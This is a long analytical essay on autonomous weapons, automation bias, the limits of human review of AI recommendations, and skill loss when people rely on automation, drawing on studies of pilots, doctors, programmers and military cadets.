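Automatic fire can stop only the attacks that are detected. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, an army investigation found that American and allied forces had intercepted most of the Iranian attacks in those hours but never detected this drone. Letting a machine decide when to fire would not have helped. Survivors complained about other failures, such as thin fortifications.

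### Which autonomous attacks are confirmed

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Defensive guns are confirmed examples, since navies and armies openly describe how they work. Drones that follow a target picked by a pilot are also well documented, but they don't meet the definition because the pilot selects the target. The evidence is much weaker for drones that search for people or vehicles and attack them without human approval.

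Writers most often cite a case from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020, and that its makers had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had picked a target by itself in that battle, or had killed anyone in doing so. The head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 has said that an operator must press a button before the drone attacks.

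In 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out a small number of autonomous strikes. The drone may well have been capable of this, but nobody independent has confirmed the strikes, and a manufacturer has an interest in making the claim.

Such claims are hard to test because the wreckage looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. An investigator would need the drone's settings and flight log, but these usually burn or stay secret. Anews notes that public information often cannot establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Autonomous attacks on people may therefore have happened without anyone being able to prove it, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that they are rare.

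### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that calls for initial operations by October 1, 2027, and for the Pentagon to choose a commander by January 7. The command's approved mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that each drone should cost less than what it destroys or what the enemy spends to stop it.

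The command doesn't exist yet. According to *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander and Congress may have to grant the budget powers Hegseth wants. A Senate bill proposes a similar command with more limited buying powers.

Neither account mentions a target for cutting positions. Under the memo, the services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by December 4. The army plans to expand its own robotics careers and add autonomous units to its aviation, armour, artillery and supply formations. Greenberg Traurig reads this as fitting autonomous systems into existing structures rather than replacing them.

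The plan is therefore more likely to change jobs than to cut them. If software lets one person supervise ten drones, a unit flying 100 drones needs 10 pilots instead of 100, but it still needs about as many people to load, launch and repair them. Because the drones are cheap, an army may also buy more of them, which could create work for the pilots it no longer needed. The bigger change would be in what officers decide, since a person supervising ten drones can give each one only a tenth of their attention.

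### Precision against volume

Supporters of these systems argue that better sensors and guidance spare civilians, because a weapon that hits its target doesn't hit the house next door. Critics answer that faster target production leads to more strikes and more total harm. Total civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm from each:

H = N × h

If precision halves the harm per strike and Maven makes ten times as many strikes possible, total harm rises fivefold. Harm per strike would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the total level. Mistaken strikes also increase with the number of strikes. If 1 percent of the sites on a list are wrong, 100 strikes hit one wrong site and 1,000 strikes hit ten.

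This arithmetic leaves out any harm that the extra strikes prevent. Some may replace cruder attacks, such as artillery fire on a whole district, or shorten a war that would have killed more people, so faster targeting could reduce the total. But *h* may also rise with *N*. An army tends to strike the targets it knows best first, so a longer list includes more doubtful ones, and staff have less time for each target.

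The record doesn't support the optimists, though it can't isolate the effect of AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross observes in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. This observation covers whole wars, in which commanders' choices about acceptable deaths matter at least as much as software. Abraham's sources, for instance, said that the Israeli military had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked. Greater accuracy wouldn't remove that harm, because the military had agreed to it in advance.

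Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he considers safer overall despite some terrible accidents. He concedes that automation could make deadly errors on a large scale. The comparison is weaker than it looks because companies can count a car's crashes per mile, whereas armies rarely publish how many of their targets turned out to be wrong. AI can also let armies attack many more targets, while a safer car doesn't make ten times as many journeys.

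Precision also prevents only errors that happen after someone has chosen the target. The missiles at Minab hit the compound they were aimed at. The mistake was in the database, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference, while a less accurate one might have missed the school. Palantir's later tools suggest that software can help with such mistakes too, by comparing old entries with new images before a strike. But this will spare civilians only if a commander is willing to take a flagged target off the list until someone has looked at it.

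## Why human supervisors miss machine errors

A commander who takes a flagged target off the list depends on the person who examines it, and that person can look straight at a mistake without noticing it. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War. They have found that people become less attentive when faults are rare, lose track of a process they only watch, and defer to a machine's advice even with better evidence in front of them.

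### Attention falls when faults are rare

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

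In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. People watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, about 1 percent of its movements, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for two hours without a break. Their detections fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Others rested for half an hour after the first 30 minutes, and their performance recovered completely.

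*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories where people at first noticed between about 67 and 85 percent of signals. By the end of the watch, one group noticed about 75 percent and the other two just over half. Mackworth found that warning people beforehand to be especially alert made no difference, but a phone call in the middle of the watch did. Relieving a supervisor every half hour therefore probably helps her more than reminding her to concentrate.

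Even with breaks, people notice a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so improving a machine can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Researchers disagree about why detection falls over time. The observer may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become less willing to report one she is unsure about, or stop looking. Experiments published in 1963 supported opposite conclusions about the first two explanations, and later studies haven't settled the matter.

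### Losing track by only watching

A supervisor who stays alert can still lose what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task in which a computer program called an expert system helped people make decisions. They varied how much of the work the program did and then made it fail. People with less situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

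Endsley and David Kaber followed this up in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a study of 30 people that included several automation failures. While the machine worked, people did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had been carrying out the actions themselves recovered better.

Suppose the supervisor in the parts plant has been adjusting the line herself all morning. When the vibration reading rises, she already knows that a colleague changed the tool at ten o'clock and that the new batch of metal is harder than usual. If software has been making the adjustments, the same facts may be on her screen, but she has to find them and work out how they fit together after the alarm sounds. This can happen on her first day with the software, before her skills have had time to fade.

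Asking the supervisor to watch more closely would help only a little. She would learn more by continuing to make some of the adjustments herself, though the software would then save less labour than intended.

### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000). Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

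The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to each of 100 events over eight short flights. The aid announced events and told its users what to do, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

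| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions. On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time, so blind faith in it doesn't explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

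The aid still improved the students' overall score. With it, they got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If an error on one of those 12 did nearly twice as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. So an aid can raise average accuracy and still be dangerous if it fails on the cases that matter most.

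Skitka tested training as a remedy in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Another group learned that they must check, and followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group learned about automation bias itself and how to avoid it, and followed 2.59. That was a real improvement, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and the training didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

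Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second person, even though both people were responsible for watching the instruments. A prompt to check can only help reviewers who would otherwise skip the check. Others may look at contrary evidence without taking it in, or notice it and discount it.

The participants were students using a simple simulator, and a wrong button press had no serious consequences. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots working in pairs still showed automation bias, so experience doesn't seem to remove it.

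### When review is worth its cost

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer stops 40 of the wrong ones but also rejects 45 good ones. The organisation carries out the other 915, of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

A reviewer needs about five and a half hours to check 1,000 cases at 20 seconds each, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each target in Gaza. At five minutes each, she needs 83 hours, or about two working weeks.

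Review pays when the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the good actions it blocks plus the cost of labour and delay. For an average case, the condition is

e × s × h > (1 − e) × r × g + c + d

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* is the share of those that the reviewer stops, and *h* is the harm each stopped one would have done. On the other side, *r* is the share of good recommendations she rejects, *g* is the value of a good action, and *c* and *d* are the costs of labour and delay per case. In the example, *e* is 0.1, *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.05.

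Suppose that blocking a good action costs $100, the reviewer costs $60 an hour and delay costs nothing. The last column shows how much harm a wrong action has to do before review saves more than it costs.

| Type of review | Wrong ones stopped | Good ones rejected | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds per case | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | $121 |
| 5 minutes, with the same results | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | $238 |
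| 5 minutes, with better results | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | $88 |
| 20 seconds, with better software | 4 of 10 | 50 of 990 | $1,333 |

Extra review time is worthwhile only if the reviewer uses it to catch more mistakes or reject fewer good recommendations. If she does, a slow review can be worthwhile when a quick one isn't. In the last row, the software makes a tenth as many errors and the reviewer is as good as before, but she has only four mistakes to catch and still rejects 50 good recommendations. A real reviewer would probably do worse, because she would see so few errors.

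Delay can also decide the matter, as it does for a ship's gun with only seconds to fire.

If a wrong action kills people, even the 20-second review easily meets the condition, but that only makes it better than no review. Sixty of the 100 wrong strikes would still go ahead, so an army that cites the review as proof of careful targeting would be claiming far too much.

A manager might respond by telling the reviewer to be stricter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study vigilance, gives an idea of what that would cost. It separates a person's ability to tell bad cases from good ones from how suspicious a case has to look before she rejects it. The usual measure of ability is

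d′ = z(share of bad cases rejected) − z(share of good cases rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer in the example scores z(0.40) − z(0.05), or 1.39. If she becomes stricter without getting any better at telling the cases apart, her score stays the same. To stop 60 of the wrong recommendations instead of 40, she would have to reject about 115 good ones instead of 45. To improve on both counts, she needs more time, better evidence or more knowledge.

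The organisation may not know how many errors its reviewer misses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends adding known errors to the reviewer's work to find out. Suppose the better software makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the organisation adds 90 fake errors. If the reviewer catches 36 of the fakes, she probably catches about 40 percent of the real errors too. Checking the fakes adds half an hour of work at 20 seconds each, or seven and a half hours at five minutes each.

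Seeding should also keep her more alert, because she now meets an error about once in 11 cases instead of once in 100. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But in a 1969 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, people who saw more targets also raised more false alarms, so seeding could make a reviewer reject more good recommendations. The evidence is indirect, since these experiments used simple tasks such as spotting a slightly larger disc in a row of discs. The fake errors need to resemble the ones reviewers miss, and an organisation may not know what those look like.

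### Advice in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how people respond to advice in a military task. They recruited 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

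In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a little more, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, people with a slight knowledge of AI know enough to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

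But changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training", and participants could not have known that the experimenters had made the advice unreliable. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows advice than of how often people are wrong to follow it.

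Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimated rates are about 8 and 18 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

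Cadets also paid more attention than matched members of the public to whether the adviser was reliable. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but cadets may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure. The survey of the public also took place three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

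Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and interpret this as a reluctance to trust algorithms. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds where the participant's first answer already matched it. Participants who kept a correct answer in those rounds would then have been counted as rejecting advice they agreed with.

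The advice in both experiments was simulated, so neither tested how well people review a current AI system. That may be harder, because today's AI errors are often plausible and a language model can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. When AI agents tried to answer researchers' unpublished questions, the researchers did reject both results. But they had worked on those questions themselves, and few reviewers know a case that well before they see the machine's answer.

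### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

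Two tasks from the same study show why the average leaves out so much. The AI was equally accurate in both, and in both a person could see its prediction before deciding.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people corrected some of the AI's mistakes and accepted its help in other cases. With the hotel reviews, they too often overruled it when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to rely on their own judgement. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

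When an organisation uses AI because it outperforms staff, giving a person the final say is likely to lower the system's accuracy, and this may become more common as AI improves. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, in which a trivial mistake can count as much as a fatal one. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if she stops the few most harmful errors. An organisation also has to know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better at the task, whereas the researchers could find out afterwards.

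Designers often try to help reviewers by showing how confident the AI is or having it explain its answer, but on average neither made a significant difference in these experiments. A confidence score may help people who know how to use it, as the cadets' response to information about testing suggests, but it is a poor substitute for understanding the task.

Assigning people and AI the parts of the work that each does better may help more. Only three of the experiments divided the work this way beforehand. In those three, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a loss.

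### Too much trust and too little

In two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The Patriot's systems for tracking aircraft and telling friends from enemies had failed, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings. The tendency to follow the machine therefore came partly from the organisation, so training individual operators to be sceptical would have solved only part of the problem.

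Human supervisors can also err when the machine is right. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The ship's data also showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The crew seem to have misread correct information at least as much as they distrusted it.

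Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655 but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and telling them to trust it less would have had the reverse effect. The crews needed a better way to tell whether the machine was right, and they had very little time to find one.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before she sees the machine's answer, so that she has to examine the evidence and the answer can't influence what she looks for. The aircraft experiments used this order, and the matched public still gave in to wrong advice in nearly a fifth of the trials where they received it. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiments don't show how much worse people would have done that way.

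Judging first takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole analysis herself. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, she could hardly do that in 20 seconds per case. The method protects against deference only if her own judgement is reasonably good. On the Vincennes, the crew's own judgement was wrong, and asking for it earlier would have given them more reason to hold on to it. The method is better suited to laboratories, where experts often have time to analyse the measurements themselves, as A-Lab's critics did.

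## Skills and knowledge that fade without practice

A reviewer can judge a case before seeing the machine's answer only if she still knows how to do the work herself. People keep that ability through practice, which automation takes away. Psychologists call the resulting loss deskilling. Deskilling develops more slowly than a lapse of attention, which can affect a skilled supervisor on any shift. Its best-known description predates today's AI by forty years.

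### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, she observed, but still leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the machine fails. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Operators keep their skills by using them. Without practice, their timing gets worse, and they find it harder to recall what they know about the process.
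2. Automation removes the routine adjustments that gave them practice, so an experienced operator gradually becomes an inexperienced one.
3. She has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than an ordinary day does.
4. The more reliable the machine is, the less often she takes over and the less prepared she is when she has to.

An operator who is out of practice may open a valve too far, see the level overshoot and then overcorrect. She also can't easily tell whether something is wrong with the plant or she has misjudged her correction. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

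The problem can take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on supervisors who had learned their skills by doing the work by hand, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have those skills. The first operators to supervise the AI at the butadiene plant in Japan had adjusted the valves themselves and knew the column well. Someone who joined the plant last year may never have controlled the column by hand, so a good record with the first group is weak evidence of how the next would cope.

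### What airline pilots keep and lose

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering-guidance display switched off. Even so, the group could scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well.

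The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they flew without the computer that normally manages the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error.

| Task without the route computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
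| Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment. Most of their serious errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next.

The experimenters also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and made some instruments give false readings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five didn't check the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better.

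Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who navigate by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how much skill the tested pilots had lost. But the pattern matches that of a 1971 study, in which newly trained pilots who had not flown for four months also kept their handling skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

This probably carries over well to a control room, where a supervisor has to diagnose a strange reading, and to a laboratory, where a chemist has to decide whether a doubtful pattern shows a new compound. Both tasks depend more on diagnosis than on manual skill. Armed forces have more experience with the problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks that they may never perform for real. Armies therefore hold exercises, but staff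 who always use Maven in them get little practice at the work it replaced.

### Doctors who search with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctor's task resembles that of a factory inspector looking for cracks or a military analyst looking for vehicles in drone footage.

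*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards the doctors used AI on some days and not on others. On the days without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent in the three months before it was introduced. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) follows 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

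| Doctors | Rate before AI | Later rate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced doctors, still using AI on other days | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced doctors, after AI was gone | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced doctors, after AI was gone | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant, and the apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. But the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent.

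The Polish result has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, less than they found without it in the first. AI usually raises detection, so this suggests that something else had changed as well.

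Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose an ability. They may have got used to the markers and searched less carefully without them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had become dependent on AI without losing the skill, and working without AI for a while could restore their performance.

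Other studies are more reassuring. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, points out that it covered a single centre and that the research team included the AI's developers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

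The Polish study is a reason to measure how well people perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill. The risk of losing skill could be greater in factories and armed forces. A doctor using AI still steers the camera and looks at the whole bowel, whereas an inspector who only rechecks the parts a camera has rejected rarely searches for faults herself.

### Learning with the answer at hand

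People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar software library. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The AI group scored 17 percent lower, which Anthropic, where Tamkin works, compares to nearly two letter grades. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

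Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the AI. Those who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 percent, while those who handed over the whole task averaged 39 percent. But each of these groups was small, and participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence than the Polish study, but on a narrower question. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the quiz came right after the tasks. The experiment shows that experienced people learned less about something new in one session, but not that they lost skills they already had or that the gap would last.

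*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one trial with about a thousand high-school students, an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and caused no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, people with an AI assistant did better on a later test without it, especially if they had asked it to explain ideas. Companies record what people produce with AI but rarely what they can do without it, and Fan concludes that the evidence can't yet show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

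A manager who sees only how well people work with AI may overestimate how well they would work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. However, their performance with AI consistently overstated how well they did afterwards on their own.

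These results apply most directly to laboratories, where staff must constantly learn new instruments and software. They are also relevant to a young intelligence analyst who sees Maven's label before she has learned to identify a vehicle. They are much less relevant to manual skills on a factory floor.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Written records can't fully preserve what an organisation's experts know, because part of that knowledge is tacit. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and talking to someone who only knew about the laser wasn't enough.

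Some of the experts didn't know which details mattered, so they weren't necessarily keeping secrets. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and a scientist could copy that from a working laser without either the scientist or the expert realising it was important.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the skills of nuclear weapons designers in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The basic physics of the bomb is public, but the designers they interviewed also relied on judgement. Computer models left things out, so designers had to decide whether a difference between a calculation and a test result was harmless. They learned to do this over years of designing and testing alongside older colleagues. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing weapons, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, its successors would have to reinvent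 part of the work. As evidence, they pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain took longer to build their first bombs than the United States had, although both had information from inside the American project.

Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons could be only partly forgotten, because a later generation would still know that a bomb is possible. The United States has since had a smaller version of this problem. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the government had forgotten how to make a material for one of its warheads. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. When engineers recreated the material, it didn't behave like the original. They eventually found that it needed an impurity present in the original ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers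 couldn't have recorded this because they hadn't known it.

A self-driving laboratory can reduce the problem because its robots follow explicit instructions and log what they do. Another laboratory can then copy a procedure more exactly than it could copy a chemist's habits. The people who look after the machines hold the remaining tacit knowledge, which may be harder to notice because the logs look complete.

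To rebuild tacit knowledge, Toyota set up about 100 workspaces in Japan where people did by hand what machines had been doing, Bloomberg reported in 2014. At one plant, workers hammered metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, a Toyota veteran of about 50 years, argued that people must understand a job before they can improve the machine that does it. According to Bloomberg, what the workers learned helped the plant cut scrap by 10 percent and shorten the production line by 96 percent. These are the company's own results, and other changes may have contributed, but they suggest that manual work can improve automation as well as protect against its failure.

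### Where senior judges come from

People who can check a machine's work usually learned by doing simpler versions of that work. A senior chemist once ran routine samples, and a senior intelligence officer once labelled images. These tasks are often the easiest to automate.

Suppose a company has 30 senior reviewers, each of whom stays for 15 years, so two leave every year. Training takes eight years and half the trainees drop out, so the company hires four juniors a year. Then it gives the junior work to AI and stops hiring juniors. For eight years the number of senior reviewers stays at 30, because people already in training replace those who leave. By year 12 it has fallen to 22, and the company starts hiring juniors again. The first of them will finish training in year 20, when only six senior reviewers remain.

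A company can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but only if other companies keep training them, and each would rather recruit from a rival than pay for training. Armed forces mostly promote officers from within, so they can't easily recruit a colonel with 20 years' experience.

Juniors who do get hired may also learn differently. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered such questions, but they still asked about business rules and overall design. This could free senior staff to teach better, but most of the juniors thought they were learning less deeply.

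The best-known evidence on junior jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The update's title also reports "No Widespread Displacement", so the gap is concentrated among young workers. If the company in the example permanently hired 19 percent fewer juniors, it would eventually have about 24 senior reviewers instead of 30.

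AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI, so a slump in technology could look like an effect of AI. The 2025 study partly addressed this by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. That removes the effect of shocks that hit all jobs in a firm equally, but not the effect of a decision to save money by hiring fewer junior programmers in particular.

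The findings of other studies also conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), whom Fan cites, found that junior hiring declined at American firms that adopted AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. The Danish data end before the most capable AI agents arrived, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones. AI has plausibly worsened young people's prospects in exposed American jobs, but the size of the effect is uncertain. None of these studies measures whether the remaining juniors are learning enough to develop good judgment.

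### A narrower range of research

Knowledge can also fade when researchers stop choosing problems that require it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics studied and 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

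One likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data. A chemist who picks targets from a large database will tend to neglect materials that few people have measured. This can help her career but still leave the field with fewer people who know how to work on those materials.

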